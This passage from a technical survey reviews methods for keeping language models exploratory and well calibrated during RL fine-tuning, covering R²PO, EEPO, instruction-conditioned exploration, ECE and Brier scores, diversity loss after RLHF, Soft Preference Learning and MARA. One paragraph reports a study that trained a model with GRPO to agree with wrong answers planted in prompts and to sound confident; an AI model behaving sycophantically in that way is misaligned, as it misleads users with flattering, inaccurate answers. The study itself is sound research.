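$$\pi_{\text{deployed}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\mathrm{LM}}(h)\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{explorer}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\mathrm{LM}}(h)+f_{\mathrm{RO}}(h)\big).$$

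The head initially outputs zero, so the two policies start out identical. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, only the head learns, from a reward for exploration. In the second, the head stays fixed and generates the solutions, while the rest of the model learns from them with a reward for correct answers and proper formatting. The developer removes the head before deployment, so exploration can affect the deployed model only through the solutions it produced during training.

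The head adds 315 million parameters to a model of 3.09 billion, about a tenth of what a second copy of the model would add. Peak memory was 60.6 gigabytes, compared with 58.5 for GRPO.

A solution's exploration reward is one divided by the number of solutions in its group with the same task reward. If six of eight solutions are correct and two are wrong, and all are formatted equally well, each correct solution gets 1/6 and each wrong one gets 1/2. The head therefore learns to make mistakes on problems that the model usually solves and to find correct answers on problems that it usually fails. This suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. But eight correct solutions that use eight different methods also have equal task rewards, so the head gets no extra reward for using different methods.

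R²PO raised the average over five mathematics and programming benchmarks from 51.7% with GRPO to 53.2% on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 62.3% to 63.3% on Qwen3-8B. An ablation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, makes it hard to credit exploration for the gain:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.74% |
| Alternating stages, no rollout head | 82.18% |
| Rollout head with the exploration reward | 83.17% |
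| Rollout head with the ordinary task reward | 83.55% |

More than half of the improvement over GRPO came from freezing different parts of the model in turn, without a second policy. The head also did slightly better when trained for the same reward as the deployed policy. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that separating the policies matters more than the exploration reward. That may be right, but a head trained for correctness could also help by supplying more correct solutions, which would have little to do with variety.

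Solutions were more varied after training with R²PO. A clustering program sorted 64 solutions to each problem into an average of 2.71 groups after R²PO, 2.52 after GRPO and 2.46 for the original model. The paper does not specify whether these solutions came from the deployed policy or the explorer, so it is unclear how much variety remained after the head was removed.

### Unlearning between samples

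The explorer in *EEPO* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) exists for only part of one training step. GRPO systems commonly keep a copy of the policy for generating text. *EEPO* has this copy write four solutions to a problem, updates it with one gradient step that makes those solutions less likely, and then has it write four more. The policy trains on all eight, and the next step begins with a fresh copy of the policy, which removes any damage the unlearning step did to the old copy.

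The unlearning step lowers the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a token in one of the first four solutions. If each token's score could be adjusted directly, the step would lower that token's score in proportion to $p$ and raise the others in proportion to their own probabilities. With $p=0.9$, an alternative with a probability of 0.09 would rise almost as much as the unlearned token fell, and a senseless token with a probability of one in a million would hardly rise. An entropy bonus doesn't protect against senseless tokens in this way. The unlearning step runs only when the recent average entropy is below 0.3. It ignores rewards, so the copy unlearns correct solutions too.

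The policy update corrects for the unlearning by dividing the policy's probability for each token by the copy's. GRPO clips this ratio, which favours the tokens that unlearning made more likely, whether or not they are better. Suppose the clip range is 20% and unlearning lowers a common token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, outside the range, so the update does not reinforce the token in a correct solution but still makes it less likely in a wrong one. If unlearning raises an alternative from 0.05 to 0.20, the ratio is 0.25, and the update reinforces the alternative in a correct solution, at a quarter of full strength, but does not make it less likely in a wrong one. Some of the entropy that the deployed policy retains may therefore come from clipping instead of from new discoveries.

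The next table gives average accuracy in percent on competition and university-level mathematics:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with a larger entropy bonus | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 35.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.6 | not tested | 44.7 |

These are the largest gains of any method in this group, but the tests are small. Each model gives one answer per problem, and the averages give a 30-problem contest the same weight as a much longer benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, the whole gain comes from five more correct answers on the AMC 2023 contest and two more on AIME 2025. Accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 45.5% to 44.3%.

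Chen and colleagues also combined unlearning with the larger entropy bonus, which raised the 3B Qwen model's average further, to 27.9%. The two methods seem to help in different ways. During training, the second four solutions had higher entropy than the first four but similar rewards, as one would want from an explorer.

A developer can also create temporary explorers by randomly perturbing the policy's weights and having each perturbed version write some of the solutions. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) reports evidence that this can improve training. The developer controls the variety of solutions by choosing how much the perturbed versions' weights differ.

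### Instructions in place of a bonus

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) append instructions to the explorer's prompt, such as to work backwards, look for a symmetry or split the problem into independent parts. They don't reward the explorer for novelty. Five of the eight solutions to each problem follow one instruction each, and the other three follow none.

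Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers under whatever instruction the model received. A second term trains the model to reproduce the correct solutions without the instruction, since users will not supply one:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,I)}[r(x,y)]-\beta_S\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid x,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, and $\pi^{+}$ is the instructed policy restricted to correct solutions. The second term treats $\pi^{+}$ as fixed. In a single run without the restriction, accuracy was 12.9% lower than with DAPO, so the restriction is as important here as it was for separate networks.

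On Qwen3-1.7B with solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens, the full method raised average accuracy from 24.4% to 25.6% over five training runs. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 1.6 points. Sharing weights without the second term gave an uncertain gain of 0.5 points. With longer solutions the full method raised accuracy by 1.0 point over three runs, and on Qwen3-4B it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

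In its first run, the version without the second term appeared to beat DAPO by 12.0%, but the gain shrank to 5.4% over three runs and 1.9% over five. Many of the differences in the tables above are no larger than 12.0%, so they might also shrink if those experiments were repeated.

Dilkes and colleagues also measured how many problems the 1.7B model could solve at least once in 256 attempts:

| Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
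|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| DAPO | 48.3% | not tested |
| Instruction-conditioned exploration | 47.5% | 50.8% |

The deployed policy answers correctly on a single attempt more often than the original model, but it solves fewer problems when each gets 256 attempts. Restoring the instructions recovers most of that loss. As with the stories in Policy Split, the explorer can still produce solutions that the deployed policy rarely gives.

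The instructions explain part of the failure at 4B. Before training, they lowered that model's score over 256 attempts from 63.3% to 55.8%, so there was no extra range to pass on. A developer could run this comparison before any training. This test is unproven, because the evidence comes from two models and the 4B model's solutions often hit the length limit.

### The designs compared

| Method | What the two policies share | What drives exploration | What reaches the deployed policy | What the study measured |
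|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Split | All weights; a system prompt separates the modes | Entropy and distance from the normal mode | Weight changes from the exploration reward, and the explorer's solutions | Accuracy, token entropy, story ratings, best of eight answers |
| R²PO | Everything except a removable head | Rewards that are rare within a group | The explorer's solutions | Accuracy, clusters of similar solutions, solution length |
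| EEPO | The same starting weights at every step | Unlearning the first four solutions | The solutions of both halves | Accuracy, entropy, pass@k |
| Instruction-conditioned exploration | All weights; instructions separate the policies | A fixed set of instructions | Weight changes from instructed training, and imitation of correct solutions | Accuracy, pass@k up to 256 attempts |

None of the four studies reports calibration, and the higher token entropy of Policy Split's normal mode is no substitute for measuring it.

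All four also train on answers that a program can check, and some of the designs would need changes before they could use human preferences. R²PO's exploration reward would stop working with an ordinary reward model. Such a model gives nearly every response a different score, so every response would be equally rare and the head would have nothing to learn from. Instruction-conditioned exploration would lose the correctness filter that its second term depends on.

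EEPO would carry over most easily because its unlearning step needs no reward. The developer could sample one response, unlearn it, sample another and ask a person to compare the two. But if the first response was good, the second would often be much worse, which would make the comparison uninformative.

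## Measurements of calibration and diversity after post-training

The explorer experiments measured accuracy, entropy and variety, but not calibration. Other researchers have measured how ordinary post-training affects calibration and diversity, and their results give an idea of how much an explorer would have to fix. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, including supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and RLVR.

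### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by the model's confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

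Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and another 40 with 40% confidence. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 20 of the 40 (50%). Confidence and accuracy differ by ten points in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. If all 100 answers fell into one bin, the average confidence would be 70%, the accuracy 68% and the ECE only 0.02, because overconfidence on some questions would cancel underconfidence on others.

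A model can also get a perfect ECE when its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example, it could do this by giving every answer a confidence of 68%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a model trained only to reduce its calibration error moved towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy on four-option questions.

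The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this. Lower is better, and the original model in the example scores 0.206, against 0.218 for the one that always gives 68%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It would stay the same if the model lowered every confidence by thirty points, so it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but not whether the percentages are accurate.

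### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the letters A to D as its next token. They can also ask the model to state its confidence in writing. In the position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also treat behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer as a measure of confidence. They warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Users have to rely on what the model writes because they don't see the probabilities.

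Wider sampling has a specific use in calibrating stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. A reward for calibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), but the models still stated one of a few high values in almost every response.

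Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 30% of the time, and its reward is minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Giving a confidence of 30% earns -0.21 on average, while giving 90% earns -0.57. But if the model outputs "30%" only once in a thousand answers, the average update towards it is about 250 times weaker than if it did so half the time. An exploration policy that often tried low values could supply the missing samples. The training signal would still have to reward calibration, and people comparing responses may prefer the one that sounds more confident. With a suitable target, the effect can be large. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training on stated uncertainty cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions from 42% to 7%.

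### What counts as a different response

Diversity has no single standard measure, and the common ones disagree about what makes two responses different:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Word sequences that are not repeats | Two phrasings of one idea count as different |
| Sentence embeddings | Distance between numerical representations of meaning | "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" can look similar |
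| Contradiction and entailment | How often sentences contradict or imply each other | Two unrelated stories do neither |
| Semantic clusters | Groups of responses with a similar meaning or method | The number of groups depends on how the program separates them |
| Distinct answers | Different final answers | Different methods count as the same, and wrong answers add to the total |

Counts of distinct answers also ignore how often each answer occurs. If 63 of 64 samples give one answer and the last gives another, the count is two, the same as for an even split. The entropy of the answers distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.08 nats for the first and 0.69 nats for the even split.

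Measured diversity also depends on which responses a researcher compares. Diversity per input is the variation among responses to the same prompt, while diversity across inputs is the variation among responses to different prompts. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt has no diversity per input, however much its replies differ across prompts. The explorer proposal is mainly about diversity per input.

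### GPT-4 and the first stage-by-stage study

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration widely known. For a subset of MMLU questions, it plotted the probability the model gave each of the four options against how often options with that probability were correct. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the base model and the RLHF model scored about equally on average on the report's multiple-choice exams. The plot compares the model before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the loss of calibration came from RLHF.

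Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, evaluated the stages separately. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example summaries of Reddit posts and then applied RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For instruction following, they used models that another group had trained in a similar way. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored the responses with the first three measures in the table.

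RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for each input compared with supervised fine-tuning. Diversity across inputs fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts, so a developer who wants to restore diversity has to check that they keep this improvement.

### Recent measurements of calibration

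Xiao and colleagues measured four open models. Three had been through DPO, and they describe the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model. The table gives the ECE on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, before and after two corrections:

| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | With calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
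| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their poor calibration, so the figures are not typical of preference-trained models. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

Their explanation is that preference training makes a model favour the winning response more strongly than people do, and that this carries over to exam questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is right. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a small $\beta$ turned a 73% preference into near certainty. But the experiments start from finished models, so they cannot show whether different preference data would have prevented the problem.

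Temperature scaling divides the scores of all the options by one number, the temperature, which the researchers fit on separate questions. With a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. An explorer would need many human labels and a second training run, so it should at least improve calibration more than temperature scaling, which takes very little work.

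Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model on 3,000 more questions with their correct answers. It reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling did on similar questions, and it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 points. On a dataset that neither correction had used, temperature scaling did about as well for Llama and better for Vicuna. When GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' responses with those of the original models, the fine-tuned models won 46% to 62% of the time. Much of the lost calibration can therefore be recovered without losing the gains from preference training.

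*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tests whether a bad reward makes calibration worse. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt and for using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. These differences could easily be due to chance ($p$ is about 0.4), so the experiment does not show that sycophancy training makes calibration collapse.

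The result doesn't show that such rewards are harmless, either. The training was short, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. Sahoo attributes this resistance partly to instruction tuning, which would mean the starting model had already had some post-training.

Developers of the newest models publish little evidence about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe their review as illustrative, not complete. Most of the benchmarks in those reports have answers that a program can check, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence as well to measure calibration. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because many responses can be good and no single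 probability measures the model's confidence in them.

### The case against blaming RLHF

The essay that questions whether RLHF narrows models more than other fine-tuning does predates the GPT-4 report. It responded to a post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that tended to answer 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples, not with RLHF, which people had blamed for the tendency. text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not favour 97. A handful of prompts asking for random numbers showed no consistent pattern, and the base model had the lowest entropy on one of them.

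According to a note added after the GPT-4 report, RLHF did lower entropy in that case, but there is still no strong argument that it causes more collapse than other fine-tuning. A commenter objected that the entropy of single tokens can miss the problem, because a model may word each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party.

The study by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence on this point than a comparison of three commercial models with partly unknown training, because it measured whole responses from models before and after RLHF. Their baseline for instruction following was trained on responses from text-davinci-003, so it already imitated an RLHF model, but RLHF still reduced its diversity. They did not measure how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured models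 at each stage of fine-tuning and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs. So the essay's tests of a single number and the tests of whole responses can both be correct.

The dissent matters for the explorer proposal because the explorer starts as a copy of the reference model. If supervised fine-tuning has already made a kind of response very rare, the explorer will also rarely produce it at first, and the KL penalty discourages the large change needed to produce it more often. A developer could start the explorer from an earlier model instead, but its responses would be less competent.

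### Varying the entropy coefficient

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* provides the most direct evidence linking an entropy bonus to confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They added $\alpha$ times the policy's average token entropy to the objective and compared four values of $\alpha$. A negative value rewards low entropy.

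For each trained model, they compared the average log-probability per token of its correct and incorrect solutions. Before training, the model generally gave correct solutions higher probabilities. After GRPO with no bonus, both kinds of solution had higher probabilities, and the gap between them was narrower. The bonus changed how strong these effects were:

| $\alpha$ | Entropy during training | Overconfidence |
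|---|---|---|
| -0.001 | Collapsed more than with plain GRPO | Highest |
| 0 | Collapsed | Second highest |
| 0.001 | Collapsed less | Third highest |
| 0.002 | Rose continuously in the later stages | Lowest |

Part of this ranking follows from the definition of entropy, because a policy with higher entropy assigns lower log-probabilities to its own solutions on average. A bonus that only made the policy vary its wording would make it look less confident on this measure, even if it gave the same wrong final answer every time.

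The gap between correct and incorrect solutions is more informative, because higher entropy alone does not widen it. A positive bonus made the gap narrow less. But the gap, like AUROC, measures only how well probabilities separate right from wrong, not whether a model that is 80% sure is right 80% of the time, and the study reports no ECE. The probability of a whole solution would be a poor estimate of confidence, since a 500-token solution with 99% probability per token has a total probability of only 0.7%, however sure the model is of the answer. As with Exploration-Distillation, the share of a problem's 64 samples that reach the same final answer would be a better estimate, and the researchers could calculate an ECE from it.

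The model was least overconfident in the setting where entropy kept rising, but a developer could not let entropy rise indefinitely. An adaptive version raises the bonus when entropy is below a target and lowers it otherwise. With the target set to the model's starting entropy, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 44.1% to 45.0% for GRPO without a bonus. Keeping entropy up therefore did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, though the calibration comparison covers only the four fixed bonus values, not the adaptive version.

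On programming problems, which were not part of the training, higher entropy was associated with lower accuracy (rank correlation -0.89). This is an argument for putting the bonus in a separate explorer, because a deployed policy trained with the bonus could be less accurate for users.

Variety of wording, measured by distinct n-grams, closely followed entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 within the four runs. Two quantities that both drift steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, but the ordering across different values of $\alpha$ makes a real link more likely. Because distinct n-grams measure only wording, they give no evidence that the policy found more methods of solving a problem.

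The training prompts also had a large effect on entropy. Final entropy was 0.118 with 17,000 problems and between 0.024 and 0.029 with 616. A developer with a narrow policy may therefore gain something from trying more varied prompts before building an explorer.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) measured both entropy and expected calibration error (ECE) in a 3-billion-parameter model. With a strict constraint keeping the model close to the base model, entropy stayed high and ECE was 0.125. With a looser constraint, entropy fell much further but ECE was almost the same, at 0.132. With no constraint, entropy fell to nearly zero. A complete collapse in entropy may be a warning sign of poor calibration, but above that level entropy seems to predict calibration poorly.

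### What an explorer could change

An explorer could improve calibration by making the deployed policy right more often. Suppose the policy gives its most likely answer 99% of the time on a set of questions, and that answer is right for 70% of them, so the ECE is 0.29. If the explorer finds correct answers that people had never compared with the policy's most likely ones, and accuracy rises to 80%, the ECE falls to 0.19 with no change in confidence. More comparisons would also correct some of the reward model's chance errors, which become confident mistakes in the policy when $\beta$ is small.

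The deployed policy still has an incentive to commit to one answer on questions that remain uncertain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues this for RLVR, claiming that without explicit entropy regularisation, every policy with the highest expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. That claim is too strong, because a mixture of two correct solutions earns the same reward. But the argument holds for a policy that cannot distinguish which of two answers is correct.

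In the earlier example, where one answer had a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%, a policy rewarded only for correct answers does best by always giving the first. The two answers differ by 0.4 in expected reward, so with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ in the policy's own objective, the best probability $q$ for the first answer satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{0.4/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.47$, the policy gives the first answer 70% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. But where the first answer has a 99% chance of being right, the same bonus makes the policy give it only 89% of the time. No single weight suits every question. (These weights are not comparable with the 0.001 and 0.002 above, which multiply an average over tokens and compete with GRPO's rescaled rewards.)

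In the explorer proposal, only the explorer's objective contains this bonus. The improvement in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* is therefore evidence for adding a bonus to the deployed policy's objective, which the proposal avoids. Training the deployed policy to imitate the explorer could pass on some of the explorer's lower confidence, but nothing would make its confidence match its chance of being right.

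### The missing comparison

No study found so far measures the calibration of a policy trained on a separate explorer's data. Some papers on exploration use "calibration" to mean other things. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the "calibration policy" supplies the other response in a comparison. In *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), calibration means controlling how strongly expert examples influence training.

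An experiment that could settle the question would train five deployed policies from the same reference model:

| Who writes the pairs | Entropy bonus in the deployed policy | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | No | The baseline |
| Reference model | No | Shows what wider sampling achieves without training an explorer |
| Explorer trained without a bonus | No | Shows the effect of using a second policy |
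| Explorer trained with a bonus | No | Tests the proposal; the difference from the run above is due to the bonus |
| Deployed policy | Yes | Shows the effect of changing the objective instead |

All five would use the same prompts, the same number of human labels and the same $\beta$, and each would need several training runs. Some prompts should have answers that a program can check, so that the researchers can calculate ECE, Brier score and accuracy for both answer probabilities and stated confidence, before and after temperature scaling. Reporting accuracy and average confidence separately would show whether a policy's calibration improved because its accuracy rose or because its average confidence fell. For open-ended prompts, sampling many responses to each one and grouping them by meaning would show how much of the explorer's diversity the deployed policy kept.

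The test also needs enough questions to detect a difference in calibration. In Sahoo's experiment, the 95% interval around each ECE extended about 0.026 on either side. If two models' errors were unrelated, detecting an ECE difference of 0.03 would take about 1,500 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.006 would take nearly 40,000. Giving both models the same questions should reduce these numbers, but a benchmark of a few hundred problems would still detect only large effects.

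## Changing the objective instead of the sampler

A developer who wants a varied or well-calibrated product can add that goal to the deployed policy's objective without changing the sampler. This is the main alternative to a separate explorer because it changes the optimum directly, whereas the explorer's data can change the optimum only by changing the reward estimate.

### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

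Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from disagreement among people. Suppose a share $p(y)$ of people prefer response $y$ to the only alternative, $y'$. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry reward then makes $p(y)$ equal to $e^{r(y)}/(e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')})$. In the usual optimum, dividing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by $(e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')})^{1/\beta}$ for both responses leaves their ratio unchanged, so

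$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the majority's answer are $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to one. It gives that answer 98.3% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which combines two terms:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

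The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is low when the policy writes text that is likely under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy a weight $\tau$ of its own and keeps $\beta$ for the cross-entropy. With two responses, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\,p(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

This is the explorer's objective applied to the deployed policy. The explorer's KL penalty already includes an entropy term with weight $\beta$, and its entropy bonus adds another $\alpha$, so $\tau=\alpha+\beta$. Slocum and colleagues call $\tau/\beta$ the global temperature, and a value of 1 gives ordinary RLHF. In the example, the majority's answer appears 97% of the time at a global temperature of 1.2, 88% at 2 and 60% at 10, where $\tau=1$.

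SPL can also correct overconfidence that the explorer's data cannot correct. In the earlier case, the model's information supported only 70% confidence in an answer, but the ordinary optimum gave that answer at odds of 11,000 to one. Under SPL with $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives it 72% of the time. If the information supported 99% confidence, the policy would give it 99.4% of the time. The same weight works for both questions because Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds, unlike the one-point rewards in the earlier example.

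But this matches the policy's probabilities to people's choices even when those choices are wrong. If 80% of raters prefer a popular misconception, the policy will repeat it about 80% of the time. Some disagreement is also error. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, one of the datasets used to test SPL, and much of this disagreement may be noise. Slocum and colleagues point out that when disagreement is noise, favouring the majority helps, much as a majority vote does.

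### Tests of Soft Preference Learning

The version they tested changes one coefficient in the DPO loss, so it trains on a fixed set of pairs:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

For the diversity test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ and global temperatures from 1 to 11, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens.

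Quality fell as the global temperature rose, but the responses never became mostly nonsense, even at a temperature of 11. This is surprising because the exact optimum at that temperature would be almost entirely nonsense in the earlier example with 50,000 senseless tokens. This probably happened because every training pair contains two sensible responses, so the loss evens out their probabilities without directly rewarding senseless text. Çağatan and Akgün also attributed some of the stability they found offline to the use of fixed pairs.

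For the mathematics test, Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. They used 200 problems from each dataset and sampled 128 attempts per problem. The table shows how often, in percent, at least one attempt was correct.

| Training and sampling | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K easy, one attempt | MATH easy, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
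| DPO | 48.8 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 17.0 |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 15.1 |

SPL helps on hard problems with many attempts, but on easy GSM8K problems its single-attempt accuracy is about ten points below DPO's. This makes it a poor choice for a product that answers once, though it could still suit an explorer, which only has to produce a good response occasionally. The best GSM8K setting corresponds to an explorer bonus of just $\alpha=0.01$, and doubling the bonus to 0.02 made the result worse than plain DPO. SPL's advantage over ordinary temperature sampling is less certain. On MATH it is at most three problems, and when both methods also excluded unlikely tokens, DPO did better on hard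 GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems.

The calibration test used the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature lowered the expected calibration error and the Brier score, eventually below their values before preference training, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. At global temperatures slightly above 1, accuracy was also higher than with DPO.

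This is the best evidence so far that more entropy in a preference objective improves calibration. But a developer might get much the same benefit from temperature scaling, without retraining. SPL's exact optimum is DPO's optimum with each response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\tau$ and rescaled. Temperature scaling does exactly this when the response is a single letter. Slocum and colleagues compared SPL only with unscaled DPO, so their test doesn't show whether SPL calibrates better than temperature scaling.

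Other results are evidence against increasing entropy. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) added a token-level entropy term to a different preference objective and found that it consistently lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of academic benchmarks, though the test used a model with only 360 million parameters. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) splits the KL penalty the same way as SPL but lowers the entropy weight to make the policy narrower.

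### When equally good answers stay unequal

Extra entropy only partly solves another problem, which is that the optimal policy can itself strongly favor one of several good responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the formula for the optimum to compare pairs of good responses. A weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. If the reference model gives two responses equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 points makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely at $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common. If the rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the responses, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this is not an exploration problem. Even when both responses have been tried and found equally good, the objective gives the policy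 no incentive to produce the rarer one more often than the reference model does.

SPL shrinks the probability ratio inherited from the reference model but does not remove it. If the reference model favours one of two equally good answers by a thousand to one, the optimal policy favours it by 32 to one at a global temperature of 2 and by two to one at 10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every response keeps a nonzero probability, as even response C does at 2.4 in a million. This does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, for whom preventing mode collapse means giving all high-reward responses high probability.

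Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses that score at least a threshold $c$. It picks an anchor $z$, the response above the threshold with the highest probability under the reference model, and sets

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\quad\text{if } r(y)\ge c.$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. In the three-response example, suppose A, B and C all have a reward of 1. MARA raises B's reward to 1.10 and C's to 1.26, and the policy then produces each response a third of the time. If C's reward is instead 2 and the threshold is 1, the policy still produces each response a third of the time, even though most people prefer C. By setting the threshold, the developer chooses which differences in quality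 to ignore.

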